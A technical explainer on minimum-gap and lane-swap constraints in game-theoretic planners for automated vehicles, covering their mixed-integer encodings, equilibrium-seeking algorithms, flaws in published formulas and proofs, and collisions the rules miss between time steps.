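# Minimum-gap and lane-change rules for automated vehicles in shared traffic

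## What do the two rules say, and what is a constraint between vehicles?

A computer plans an automated vehicle's speed and lane for the next few seconds, and the vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the plan. When several automated vehicles share a multi-lane road, plans that are harmless individually can cause a crash when carried out together. Planning software for motorways therefore often includes two safety rules that restrict how the vehicles' plans can be combined. One keeps vehicles in the same lane a minimum distance apart. The other forbids two side-by-side vehicles from swapping lanes at the same moment.

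The second rule addresses an accident between two cars travelling level with each other on a motorway, each signalling a move into the other's lane. Each car's planner correctly predicts that the other car will change lanes, leaving its own target lane free in the next step. Both cars move, and they collide on the way across.

Fabiani and Grammatico (2018), in *A Mixed-Logical-Dynamical model for Automated Driving on highways*, used this case to show that a distance requirement is not enough. If only one of the cars changed lanes, it would arrive right beside the other in the same lane, and the distance requirement would rule the move out. If both change, they are in different lanes before the move and in different lanes after it. At no moment in the plan do they share a lane, so the requirement never applies. Hence two rules:

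- The gap rule: vehicles in the same lane must be at least the minimum separation apart.
- The swap rule: two vehicles side by side in adjacent lanes may not move into each other's lanes in the same time step.

Under the gap rule, a car changing lanes must leave the minimum separation from both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind in its new lane. The swap rule still allows two cars to move into each other's lanes, but one must drop back or pull ahead first.

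### Where the pair comes from

Both rules appear in the 2018 paper and, in clearer wording, in the journal version, *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer Potential Game* (2020). The original swap rule also requires the vehicle in the lower-numbered lane to give way by staying where it is, because the higher lanes are for overtaking and traffic should be able to return from them easily. The two rules came with a condition on relative speed, meant to stop a fast vehicle from driving through a slower one between two steps of the plan.

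*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, January 2026) restated the pair for a new planning method. This version has only the gap rule and the swap rule, without the extra speed condition or a fixed choice of who gives way.

The concern is older than either version. *The Design of Platoon Maneuver Protocols for IVHS* (Hsu, Eskafi and colleagues, 1991), from California's automated-highway programme, required a car to check before changing lanes that the space next to it was vacant and that no other car was planning to move into that space. In August 1997, the same programme ran eight Buicks on a motorway in San Diego with 6.5-metre gaps between them. The cars coordinated their lane changes by radio, according to the fact sheet *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*.

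### Position, lane and time step

A planner of this kind describes a vehicle by its position (distance along the road in metres), its speed in metres per second, and its lane number, counted from the right in both formulations. The lane number is a whole number, so a car is in lane 1 at one moment and in lane 2 at the next, and the plan does not represent the crossing between them.

Time steps are equal slices of time, and the planning horizon is how far into the future the plan extends. Käfer and colleagues simulate a horizon of about nine seconds in steps of 0.3 seconds, while the 2020 paper uses steps of three seconds and a horizon of twelve. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels nine metres in the shorter step and ninety in the longer one.

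In a lane, the leader is the vehicle ahead and the follower is the one behind. Their separation is the difference between their positions along the road, while the bumper gap is the free road between the leader's rear and the follower's front. If the follower is at 100 metres, the leader is at 130 metres and each car is 4.5 metres long, the separation is 30 metres and the bumper gap is 25.5 metres. The difference hardly matters at motorway distances, but at a separation of five metres these two cars have half a metre between them.

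The gap rule sets a lower limit on separation, called the minimum separation and written d^s. A sensible value depends on speed, braking and what counts as a safe distance. The swap rule also needs a limit, to define when two vehicles are "side by side". In Fabiani and Grammatico's simulations, two vehicles are side by side when their separation is at most five metres, roughly one car length. Käfer and colleagues use the minimum separation instead, so their swap rule applies to vehicles farther apart whenever d^s exceeds five metres.

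### How one car's choice removes options from another

A planner compares plans by their cost, a number that grows with whatever the designers want less of. In Käfer and colleagues' example, the cost rises with how far the vehicle departs from its desired speed and lane, and with acceleration, braking and lane changes. The planner compares only feasible plans, which are those that satisfy all the constraints given the plans of the other vehicles.

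Some constraints concern only one vehicle. Engine power, for example, limits acceleration regardless of traffic. The gap rule is a coupled constraint, a condition on one vehicle's plan that depends on another vehicle's plan. Suppose a follower is 30 metres behind its leader, the minimum separation is 20 metres and the time step is one second. The gap can shrink by at most 10 metres in that step. If the leader drives at 25 metres per second, the follower may drive at up to 35. If the leader slows to 20, the follower's limit drops to 30. The same plan to drive at 32 is therefore feasible for the follower in the first case but infeasible in the second.

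The follower's plan also limits the leader's speed. If the follower's plan is fixed at 32 metres per second, the leader may not go below 22. Fabiani and Grammatico describe such a pair as competing for the free space on the lane.

Lane choices depend on each other in the same way. Suppose car A is in lane 1 of a three-lane road, car B is in lane 3, and the empty lane 2 is the target lane for both. In the next step, the cars will be eight metres apart along the road, and the minimum separation is again 20 metres. Changing lanes carries a penalty of 4 for either car. Staying out of the target lane carries a penalty of 10 for A and 6 for B.

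| Car A | Car B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays in lane 1 | stays in lane 3 | 10 | 6 | satisfied |
| moves to lane 2 | stays in lane 3 | 4 | 6 | satisfied |
| stays in lane 1 | moves to lane 2 | 10 | 4 | satisfied |
| moves to lane 2 | moves to lane 2 | 4 | 4 | violated |

Each car has two options as long as the other stays put. Once one of them moves, the other has a single option left.

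The last row also has the lowest combined cost for the two cars, so it matters whether the designers write the gap rule as a hard constraint or as a penalty, an amount added to the cost of a plan that breaks the rule. A hard constraint excludes that row however low its cost. With a penalty of 1 per car, each car's cost would be 5 if both moved. That is still lower than either car's cost for staying out, so both would move and end up eight metres apart. A penalty of 20 would prevent this. A penalty works only if it exceeds whatever a vehicle can gain by breaking the rule, and the designers have to know that gain in advance. The weakness of a hard constraint is that the planner may find no plan that satisfies it.

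The gap and swap rules are hard constraints in both published versions. Planners can also combine hard constraints with penalties. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) puts shared safety constraints on the two vehicles' plans and also penalizes each vehicle for coming too close to the other.

### Best responses and equilibrium

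With coupled constraints, what car A should do depends on B's plan. A vehicle's best response is its lowest-cost feasible plan when the other vehicles' plans are held fixed. If B stays in lane 3, A's best response is to move, which has a cost of 4, compared with 10 for staying. If B moves, A's best response is to stay, because that is its only feasible plan.

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a set of jointly feasible plans in which no vehicle can lower its own cost by switching to another feasible plan while the others keep theirs. "Generalized" means that each player's options can depend on what the others choose. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the players' choices affect one another's costs but not the options available. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the idea to a 1952 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu, who built on it in his work with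 Kenneth Arrow on markets two years later.

The three-lane example has two such equilibria. In one, A moves and B stays, and in the other, B moves and A stays. Both cars staying put is feasible but is not an equilibrium, since either car could lower its cost by moving alone. The total cost is 10 if A gets the lane and 14 if B does, but once B has the lane, B cannot lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. Other problems can have infinitely many equilibria. In an example from Facchinei and Kanzow, two players each choose a number, and the sum may not exceed 1. The first player's ideal number is 1 and the second player's is one half. Any split that gives the first player between one half and 1, and the second player the remainder, is an equilibrium.

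Fabiani and Grammatico call their vehicles "selfish" in the technical sense that each planner minimises only its own vehicle's cost. Käfer and colleagues explicitly assume that a vehicle's cost depends only on its own plan, and that vehicles interact only through the gap rule and the swap rule. The 10 added to A's cost when it is shut out of lane 2 does not appear in B's cost. Without the rules, the problem would split into separate planning problems, one per vehicle, and a collision would add nothing to any vehicle's cost. Safety in this formulation therefore depends entirely on the rules, and a planner can choose any close pass they allow.

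Some models couple vehicles through their costs as well as through collision constraints. One example is the motorway-merging test in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026), where up to eight cars all head for the left lane.

Separate costs make an equilibrium easier to find. The vehicles start from a joint plan that obeys both rules and take turns revising it, each switching to its best response. A revision cannot break a rule, because the revising vehicle checks its new plan against the fixed plans of all the others. It also lowers the sum of all the costs by exactly as much as it lowers that vehicle's own cost. If a vehicle revises only when this lowers its cost by more than some small set amount, the revisions eventually stop, because the sum cannot fall for ever. No vehicle can then lower its cost by more than that amount by changing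 its plan alone. Which equilibrium they reach can depend on the starting plans and the order of turns, as Käfer and colleagues note. In the three-lane example, the car that revises first gets the lane.

The cars have to take turns revising their plans. If A and B start in the outer lanes and revise at the same instant, each computes its best response on the assumption that the other will stay put, both move, and they arrive eight metres apart in lane 2. This resembles the opening accident, in that each car calculates correctly but relies on a plan that the other is just then giving up or carrying out.

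The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi raised a general form of this difficulty in 1983. Facchinei and Kanzow quote his argument that a problem of this type is not really a game, because each player must know the others' choices to learn which options are open, and the others are in the same position. They consider this view too narrow, because a mechanism outside the game may enforce the constraints, and engineers often use the equilibrium simply as a way to find a good outcome. In their telecommunications example, a single decision maker computes the equilibrium and puts it into effect, so they write that "no one is really playing a game".

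That defence works well for a central computer that plans for every vehicle on a stretch of road. For vehicles that plan separately, Fabiani and Grammatico replace the central computer with communication, assuming that the vehicles send each other their decisions without delay or lost messages. Naidja and colleagues could not assume this, because the other party in their test was a human driver. At a junction without signals on a test track in Versailles, their automated Renault Zoé computed both its own plan and a predicted plan for the human in under 50 milliseconds, but the human remained free to do something else. Fabiani and Grammatico point out that if a neighbour departs from the plan assumed in the calculation, the resulting plan may no longer be optimal or safe.

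## How are the rules written into the vehicles' planning problems?

Planning software finds the best plan with an optimisation solver, which accepts only variables, equations and inequalities. The rule "Vehicles in the same lane must be 20 metres apart" is hard to write in that form because the inequality applies only if the vehicles share a lane, and the solver chooses lanes and distances together. Fabiani and Grammatico handle the "if" with extra variables that switch inequalities on and off. Käfer and colleagues cut the unsafe stretches out of each lane beforehand and look for the best route through what remains.

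### Motion, lanes and rules as formulas

In the 2026 model, vehicle i has a position s_i, a speed v_i and a lane z_i at each time step t. The planner chooses an acceleration a_i and a lane-change signal b_i, which is −1 for a move to the right, 0 for staying and 1 for a move to the left. With Δt for the length of a step, three equations carry the vehicle forward:

- s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + Δt · v_i(t)
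- v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + Δt · a_i(t)
- z_i(t+1) = z_i(t) + b_i(t)

Further inequalities keep the speed and acceleration within the vehicle's limits and the lane number within the lanes that exist. For example, a car at 100 metres in lane 1 is driving at 30 metres per second when it brakes at 2 metres per second squared and signals left. After one 0.3-second step, it is at 109 metres in lane 2, driving at 29.4 metres per second.

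The car would also have been at 109 metres without braking, because the position equation uses the speed at the start of the step. Braking affects the position only one step later. This delay hardly matters with 0.3-second steps, but Fabiani and Grammatico use the same scheme with three-second steps, so braking now doesn't affect the car's planned position until the six-second mark.

For two vehicles i and j, let d = s_j − s_i, which is positive when j is ahead and negative when j is behind. The separation is the size of d without its sign, written |d|. The rules are then:

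- Gap rule: if z_i(t) = z_j(t), then |d(t)| ≥ d^s.
- Swap rule: if |d(t)| ≤ d^s and the two lanes are adjacent, then z_i(t+1) must differ from z_j(t), and z_j(t+1) must differ from z_i(t).

Käfer and colleagues describe the swap rule in words as a ban on simultaneous swaps, but the "and" in the formula makes it stricter. Suppose i is in lane 1 and j is beside it in lane 2. If j moves to lane 3 while i moves to lane 2, the vehicles have not swapped lanes, but the formula forbids this because i has entered the lane that j occupied a step earlier. To ban only swaps, the formula needs "or", so that at least one of the two vehicles must stay out of the other's lane. Fabiani and Grammatico's older work has the same mismatch. It defines lateral safety with "and", but its proof treats a pair as unsafe only if both vehicles enter each other's lanes.

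The lane-change signal also differs between the models. In the 2026 version, a signal of 1 makes the car change lanes, and the example cost function penalizes it. In the earlier version, an indicator only permits a lane change in the next step, and the cost function used in the simulations ignores indicators. A car can therefore signal right and stay in its lane without penalty. Under the earlier swap rule, that signal is enough to stop a neighbour in the lower lane from moving left.

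### Switches made of zeros and ones

A problem is mixed-integer when some of its variables must be whole numbers and others may take any value in a range. Fabiani and Grammatico add whole-number variables that can only be 0 or 1. One of them, α, is 1 if the two vehicles are in the same lane. Another, β, is 1 if vehicle j is ahead of vehicle i. With these two switches the gap rule becomes a single inequality:

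α · [β · (d^s − d) + (1 − β) · (d^s + d)] ≤ 0

With a minimum separation of 20 metres it works out as follows.

| Where vehicle j is | α | β | Left-hand side | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m ahead, other lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | satisfied |
| 30 m ahead, same lane | 1 | 1 | 20 − 30 = −10 | satisfied |
| 12 m ahead, same lane | 1 | 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 | violated |
| 12 m behind, same lane | 1 | 0 | 20 − 12 = 8 | violated |

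The formulation still needs a way to force each switch to the right value. The inequality also multiplies variables together, so a solver for linear constraints cannot handle it.

Large constants do the forcing. Suppose d always lies between −200 and 200 metres. Two inequalities then tie β to the sign of d:

- 200 · β ≤ d + 200
- 200.1 · β ≥ d + 0.1

If j is 30 metres ahead, the lower line becomes 200.1 · β ≥ 30.1. Zero is too small, so β must be 1, which also satisfies the upper line because 200 is less than 230. If j is 30 metres behind, the upper line becomes 200 · β ≤ 170, so 1 is too large and β must be 0. The 0.1 is a small tolerance that makes d = 0 count as "ahead". It also makes the model exclude values of d just below zero, such as −0.05, because neither 0 nor 1 satisfies both lines there. This is harmless as long as the tolerance is tiny.

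The three products in the gap rule get similar treatment. Each becomes a variable of its own: f = α · β · d, g = α · d^s and h = α · d. The minimum separation, d^s, is also a variable because it depends on the vehicle's speed in this model. For each product, four inequalities force the new variable to equal the original quantity when its switch is 1 and zero when its switch is 0. The gap rule becomes g + h − 2f ≤ 0. In the third row of the table, the left side is 20 + 12 − 24 = 8, the same violation as before.

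A shorter encoding is possible. Ma, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Managing connected and automated vehicles with flexible routing at "lane-allocation-free" intersections*, plan centrally for all the vehicles at a junction without signals. They write the gap rule in one line, with a switch ρ for "same lane" and a large number M:

|d| ≥ d^s − M · (1 − ρ)

With d^s = 20 and M = 1,000, two vehicles in the same lane (ρ = 1) must be at least 20 metres apart. In different lanes ρ can be 0, and the inequality then requires a separation of at least −980 metres, which is always true. Being in the same lane forces ρ to be 1, but being in different lanes leaves it free, so the solver can choose 0 whenever the gap rule would restrict the vehicles. Constraining ρ in only one direction takes fewer inequalities than Fabiani and Grammatico's approach, which constrains each switch in both directions.

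The absolute value adds another "if", because the linear constraint that applies depends on which vehicle is ahead. This requires a second switch, and M must be large enough to turn off the constraint that doesn't apply. If j is 150 metres behind and M is only 100, the constraint for "j is ahead" still requires d to be at least −80, and the solver rejects a harmless plan. But a very large M slows the solver. Solvers usually begin by letting the switches take fractional values, and with M = 1,000, a value of 0.98 for "same lane" already reduces the required separation to zero. The fractional solution is then a poor guide to the final one, so the solver has to try many more combinations of zeros and ones.

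Switches can also determine which vehicle goes first. *Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints* (2024) models urban traffic where each vehicle follows a predetermined path and adjusts only its speed. Each passing order activates its own set of linear constraints.

### The size of the problem, and a test that is always true

The 2018 preprint gives the size of the encoding as 21 auxiliary variables and 71 constraints. But its formula for the total uses 67 constraints per neighbour and time step, which matches the number of inequalities listed for one neighbour, plus nine per time step for the vehicle itself. The journal version needs 28 variables and 88 constraints per neighbour and time step, mainly because its condition on relative speed also checks whether the two vehicles will still share a lane one step later.

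In the journal version, a car with eight neighbours and a horizon of four steps has 2,844 constraints and 916 variables. With the thirty steps that Käfer and colleagues use, the same car would have more than 21,000 constraints. Three-second steps keep the problem small, but they represent the road only coarsely.

One of the switches in the 2018 preprint is always 1 because its two conditions are joined with "or" instead of "and". The swap rule should apply only to vehicles that are side by side, which in the simulations means that d is between −5 and 5 metres. Both d ≤ 5 and d ≥ −5 must therefore hold. With "or", one condition is enough, and every distance meets at least one. For example, if j is 40 metres ahead, d ≤ 5 is false but d ≥ −5 is true.

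The mistaken "or" also appears in Fabiani and Grammatico's journal version, in both the logical condition and the inequalities derived from it. As printed, the constraint is stricter than intended and bars a swap between adjacent lanes at any distance within the range where the model counts vehicles as neighbours. Two cars 100 metres apart cannot exchange lanes in the same step, even though the swap would be safe. The proof of lateral safety still holds, because the printed constraint excludes everything the intended one does. Replacing "or" with "and" corrects the error without enlarging the problem, because each version takes three inequalities.

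### A route through the free stretches

The 2026 method relies on vehicles planning in turns. When the ego vehicle (the one revising its plan) computes its best response, every other vehicle's plan is a fixed list of positions and lanes. The planner can therefore compute which positions the ego vehicle may not occupy in each lane at each time step.

In one example time step, a three-lane road is 400 metres long and the minimum separation is 20 metres. Lane 1 is empty, lane 2 has cars at 100 and 200 metres, and lane 3 has one at 250 metres. In each lane, the planner removes all positions less than 20 metres from a car. This leaves lane 1 whole, splits lane 2 into three stretches (0 to 80, 120 to 180 and 220 to 400 metres), and splits lane 3 into two. The cars in lane 2 are 100 metres apart, so the ego vehicle has a 60-metre slot between them. If they were only 30 metres apart, there would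 be no slot.

Cutting lane 2 into free stretches gives the solver convex sets to work with. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Each stretch is convex, but the free space in the lane as a whole is not, because the line from a free point behind a car to a free point ahead of it runs through the car. Within a convex set, and with a suitably shaped cost function, an optimiser can improve a plan step by step without getting stuck at one that is best only among similar plans.

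Each stretch at each time step becomes a vertex of a graph, and the planner joins two vertices by an edge if the ego vehicle can get from one stretch to the other in one step. An edge may lead to the same lane or a neighbouring one, and the change of position and speed must obey the equations of motion. A car at 30 metres per second covers nine metres in 0.3 seconds, so no edge leads from the stretch that ends at 80 metres to the one that begins at 120. To pass the car at 100 metres, the ego vehicle has to use another lane.

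The planner then removes the edges that would complete a forbidden swap. If a car close beside the ego vehicle plans to move from lane 2 to lane 1 in the next step, the planner removes the ego vehicle's edge from lane 1 to lane 2 for that step. It needs no switch for "the other car signals right", because the other car's plan is already fixed.

The remaining structure is called a graph of convex sets. A plan is a path through this graph, with an exact position and speed within each stretch, and the path's length is the plan's cost. In the example cost function of Käfer and colleagues, the penalties for speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes are each a weight times the square of the amount penalised. Suppose a car's weights are 0.5 for speed, 10 for lane and 7 for lane changes. Staying in its preferred lane behind a leader 5 metres per second slower than its desired speed adds 12.5 per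 step. Driving at the desired speed in the next lane adds 10 per step, plus 14 for moving out and back. Leaving acceleration aside, overtaking has the lower total cost if it saves the car at least six steps, or 1.8 seconds, behind the slow leader.

The graph is small compared with the number of choices it represents. Each other car adds at most one stretch, so with three lanes and three other cars the graph has at most six vertices per time step, or 180 over thirty steps. A car that starts in the middle lane has about 150 billion possible sequences of lanes over the same period.

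Finding the shortest path is still hard in general, since the length of each edge depends on where within the stretches the car drives. The planner therefore solves a relaxed problem that lets a path take half of one edge and half of another. If the answer uses only whole edges, the relaxation is tight and the path is a true best response. Otherwise, a car cannot drive the resulting plan. For example, a car behind a slow leader, with equally attractive lanes to the left and right, might receive half a move in each direction. Käfer and colleagues found the relaxation very tight in all their simulations, but they have no proof that it always is, and they say it can fail badly when costs are symmetric.

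### When two vehicles need different gaps

So far every vehicle has had the same minimum separation, but the 2026 model lets each vehicle have its own. Joint feasibility then requires every pair of vehicles in a lane to be separated by at least the larger of their two values. The graph construction, as printed, uses only the ego vehicle's value.

Suppose car A has a minimum separation of 15 metres and car B has one of 25. On A's turn, the planner excludes the 15 metres of road ahead of and behind B. It finds a good plan that puts A in B's lane, 18 metres ahead of B, which satisfies A's rule but breaks B's. On B's turn, the planner excludes the 25 metres ahead of and behind A, and B's currently planned position falls inside that stretch. B must slow down to widen the gap by seven metres, or change lanes. If it can't do either in time, it has no feasible plan, even though A's move created the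 conflict.

The swap rule has the same weakness. When the two cars are in adjacent lanes and 20 metres apart, A's planner does not classify them as side by side, but B's does. Using the larger of the two vehicles' minimum separations when building either vehicle's graph fixes both rules. The problem does not arise if all vehicles share one value, and Käfer and colleagues do not include the minimum separation among the parameters they vary at random in their simulations.

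In the older model, the minimum separation grows with a vehicle's own speed, so the values are usually unequal. Fabiani and Grammatico avoid the difficulty by defining a best response so that the new joint plan must satisfy the neighbours' constraints as well as the ego vehicle's. A program that loaded only the ego vehicle's constraints would bring the difficulty back.

### Taking turns, and why the costs fall

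Both methods start from a joint plan that obeys the rules and let the vehicles revise it in turn. In each round of the 2026 algorithm, every vehicle takes one turn in a fixed order. On its turn, a vehicle rebuilds its graph from the others' latest plans, solves for a best response, and replaces its own plan with it. The algorithm stops when the total cost changes by less than a set tolerance, or after a maximum number of rounds.

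Fabiani and Grammatico offer two planning schedules. In one, the algorithm picks a single vehicle at each turn. In the other, vehicles ahead plan before those behind. If two vehicles are level, the faster one plans first, and if their speeds are also equal, the one in the higher lane does.

The sum of the costs, written Φ, is a potential function because when one vehicle switches plans, Φ changes by the same amount as that vehicle's cost. If vehicle i cuts its cost from 60 to 45, Φ falls by 15. Since no cost is negative, Φ cannot fall below zero.

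The minimum saving that Fabiani and Grammatico require before a vehicle changes its plan, ε, therefore limits the number of changes. If Φ starts at 500 and ε is 1, there can be at most 500 changes, and the final joint plan is a generalized Nash equilibrium to within ε. The bound does not predict how quickly the process ends. Their simulations set ε to 10⁻¹², which would allow hundreds of trillions of changes, but the simulation with nine cars took 27 iterations.

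In *A Universal Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Approach in Structured Roads*, Meng, Huang and Ma (2024) apply a mixed-integer potential game to connected vehicles on road layouts other than motorways, because most existing methods suit only one kind of scenario.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

A relaxed solver may return a plan that is slightly worse than the best response, and Käfer and colleagues prove their convergence theorem for this case. They define a vehicle's regret as how much better it could do by switching to its best feasible plan while the others keep theirs. The theorem states that if every update comes within some fixed error of the best response, then in the long run no vehicle's regret exceeds that error.

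The assumptions are that at least one feasible joint plan exists, that the set of feasible joint plans is closed and bounded, that Φ has a lower limit, and that the error has a fixed upper limit across all vehicles and rounds. Physical limits on speed and road length satisfy most of these assumptions. The error limit is the most demanding one, and Käfer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify because the relaxation can be arbitrarily loose in special cases.

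The published proof also infers from one large improvement in a round that Φ is lower at the end of the round by at least as much. This holds only if the other vehicles' updates in that round do not raise Φ, which the assumptions do not guarantee. An inexact update can raise it. For example, if a vehicle's present plan has a cost of 40, its best response has a cost of 39 and the error limit is 3, the solver may return a plan with a cost of 42, which raises Φ by 2.

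The older algorithm's acceptance test would close this gap in the proof. Under that test, a vehicle keeps its present plan unless the new one lowers its objective value by at least ε, so it can never raise Φ. The vehicles then stop changing plans after finitely many turns, and by that point none can lower its objective value by more than ε plus the error limit. Φ fell in every round of the 100 randomised simulations of the 2026 method, so the weakness did not show in practice.

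In *Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems*, Fabiani, Franci and colleagues instead add penalty terms designed for whole-number variables to the problem each player solves. They prove that their algorithms converge to an approximate equilibrium when players use approximate best responses.

The 2026 stopping test has a related flaw. It measures the change in Φ over a whole round, so a rise in one vehicle's cost can cancel a fall in another's and end the search while both plans are still changing. Käfer and colleagues suggest checking each vehicle's regret instead.

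### Reaching an equilibrium is not the same as being safe

Fabiani and Grammatico first prove a feasibility lemma about the rules on where vehicles may be. It shows that if the starting plan obeys all the constraints, so does the joint plan after every turn. They then prove separately that the turns lead to an approximate equilibrium, in which no vehicle could do much better by changing only its own plan.

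The order is useful in a moving car, where planning time is limited. If the vehicles have a tenth of a second to agree and run out of time after two rounds, their current joint plan still obeys both rules, even if one vehicle could have had a faster lane. Convergence affects how efficient the plan is and whether a selfish planner has a reason to deviate from it.

The algorithms take the starting plan as given, and feasibility depends on it. If a search begins with two cars too close together, the resulting plans are not guaranteed to be feasible. If one car has no feasible reply to the other's plan, having the cars replan in turn cannot help. The lemma also covers only the constraints as written. If they allow a crash between two time steps, every plan in the sequence may contain that crash, and so may the equilibrium.

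The guarantee covers even less when the vehicles exchange less information. The results above require the vehicles to send one another their plans for the whole horizon after each revision. To reduce communication, Fabiani and Grammatico also describe a version in which the vehicles share only their next step, estimate the rest of their neighbours' plans, carry out that step and then plan again. The joint plan is then guaranteed to obey the rules only for the next step, which lasts three seconds in their simulations. Whether later steps obey the rules depends on the estimates, and the method assumes that a feasible joint plan will exist each time the vehicles replan.

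## Which collisions do the two rules exclude, and which do they miss?

The planner applies both rules only at the boundaries between time steps. The gap rule alone therefore allows two cars that are side by side to swap lanes, because they are in different lanes at the start and end of the step, even though they collide in between.

The swap rule excludes this collision, but others can still happen between sampled moments. A fast follower can pass through its leader, and a car changing lanes can hit a vehicle in the lane it is leaving or in the one it is entering.

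### Four moves by two cars

Suppose two cars travel level with each other at the same speed, the minimum separation is 20 metres, and each car's planner has the other car's plan. The table shows four things the cars might do in one step, with the last two columns covering the two versions of the swap rule. The swap-only version (written with "or") bars the cars only from trading lanes. The no-entry version (written with "and") bars each car from entering the other's current lane.

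| Move | Car i | Car j | Gap rule | Swap-only version | No-entry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car moves over | 1 → 2 | stays in 2 | forbids | permits | forbids |
| The cars trade lanes | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Both enter the middle lane | 1 → 2 | 3 → 2 | forbids | permits | permits |
| One enters as the other leaves | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | permits | permits | forbids |

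The gap rule covers every move that ends with both cars in the same lane, so a swap rule is needed only when the cars trade lanes. If the cars converge on the middle lane from lanes 1 and 3, the gap rule applies but neither version of the swap rule does, because those two lanes are not adjacent.

Fabiani and Grammatico's give-way requirement gives priority to the car in the higher lane but does not guarantee it space to move into. The gap rule forbids car j from moving into lane 1 while car i stays there, because the two would then be level in the same lane.

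The last move in the table satisfies the swap-only version but breaks the no-entry version, which makes it a counterexample to Fabiani and Grammatico's second safety proposition. Under the proposition, every pair of vehicles satisfies the no-entry version if the vehicles start from feasible speeds and lanes, the planner enforces the swap rule, and the side-by-side distance is "sufficiently large". In the last move, both cars signal left. The swap rule takes effect only when the cars signal towards each other, so it does not apply and the plan is feasible. The proof establishes the swap-only version.

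Designers of planners for groups of robots face the same choice. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a swapping conflict, in which two robots trade places, from a following conflict, in which one robot enters a place that another occupied a step earlier. Forbidding following also rules out swapping. Most of the search-based planners the paper describes forbid only swapping, while some planners of other types forbid both.

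On a road, the argument for the no-entry version is that j may leave its lane late. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and a lane change takes five seconds, with the sideways speed rising and falling like half a sine wave. If i and j start moving left together, their sides stay 1.7 metres apart throughout. If j starts 1.6 seconds after i, they touch. Such delays are plausible. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports motorway tests near Nashville in which drivers took back the steering wheel partway through a few automated lane changes, and these took longer than the uninterrupted ones.

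Holding i back for one three-second step raises the delay that the cars can tolerate from 1.6 to 4.6 seconds. With 0.3-second steps, the tolerance rises only to 1.9 seconds, because the plan puts j in lane 3 after one step and i may then follow. The drawback of the no-entry version is that cars driving abreast cannot all shift one lane to the left in the same step, even if they would move exactly together.

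### Cars that are level only for part of a step

The versions also give different results when the cars' speeds differ. Suppose i is in lane 1, four metres behind j in lane 2, and drives 8 metres per second faster. Three seconds later, at the end of the step, i is 20 metres ahead of j and the plan puts it in lane 2. The gap rule permits this because the cars share a lane only at the end of the step, when they are 20 metres apart. The swap-only version also permits it. But if the cars are 4.5 metres long, i needs just over a second to get clear of j, and it hits j if it crosses the lane marking before then. The plan does not specify when i crosses within the step. The no-entry version would forbid the move because the cars start side by side.

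If i started 10 metres behind j and drove 10 metres per second faster, neither version would apply under Fabiani and Grammatico's five-metre side-by-side limit. Yet three seconds later i would have passed j and would again be 20 metres ahead.

Five metres is too short a gap to prevent even the swap that the rule targets. If j is six metres ahead of i in the next lane and i is 2 metres per second faster, the rule does not apply at the start of a three-second step, so the cars may trade lanes. Halfway through the step, they are three metres apart along the road, less than a car length, and both are crossing the same lane marking.

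To exclude this collision, the side-by-side distance must be at least a vehicle length plus the most that the separation can shrink in one step. For 4.5-metre cars with a relative speed of up to 10 metres per second, that is 34.5 metres with three-second steps and 7.5 metres with 0.3-second steps, provided that the cars finish crossing within the step. The misprinted "or" in Fabiani and Grammatico's constraint happens to exclude this collision, so replacing it with "and" means also raising the five-metre distance.

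### Passing through a leader

The gap rule restricts the size of the separation but not its sign. A follower that is 10 metres behind its leader at one time step and 10 metres ahead at the next satisfies |d| ≥ 10 at both. To jump the forbidden stretch, the follower has to gain at least 2d^s on the leader in one step, so a plan can contain such a jump if the closing speed is at least 2d^s / Δt.

With d^s = 10 metres, the threshold is 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h) for a three-second step and 66.7 metres per second (240 km/h) for a 0.3-second step. A speed difference of 24 km/h between a car and a lorry is ordinary.

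Fabiani and Grammatico describe how two reasonable plans can produce the jump. A follower accelerates to save time while its leader slows down to save fuel. Each car can find a plan that satisfies the gap rule, but the cars would collide on the road.

Käfer and colleagues have no rule against jumping past a vehicle between time steps and rely on the steps being short. The highest desired speed in their randomised simulations is 160 km/h, at which a car covers 13.3 metres in one 0.3-second step. A car at that speed cannot jump a stationary vehicle if d^s is more than about 6.7 metres. The planner could also prevent such jumps explicitly by leaving out every graph edge that takes the ego vehicle from behind another vehicle to ahead of it while both stay in the same lane.

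This problem arises in robot planning with obstacles of all kinds. *Iterative MILP Methods for Vehicle Control Problems* derives the longest safe time step for a vehicle near a round obstacle. The planner draws a larger circle around the obstacle and keeps every sampled position outside it. The shortest straight path across the larger circle that touches the obstacle just grazes it. If the vehicle travels less than the length of that path between checks, it cannot reach the obstacle without a check falling inside the larger circle. For an obstacle of radius three metres and a larger circle of radius five metres, that length is eight metres, so a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs a check at least every 0.4 seconds. In a single lane, the forbidden stretch is 2d^s long, and the same reasoning gives the threshold above.

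A planner can shorten the steps or enlarge the forbidden area. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira (2025) explain in *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* that shorter steps make the optimisation problem harder to solve, while larger forbidden areas lead to overcautious plans or leave no feasible plan. A later remedy, which they treat as standard, requires two successive positions to lie on the same side of an obstacle. For two cars in a lane, this means the follower must still be behind its leader at the next step.

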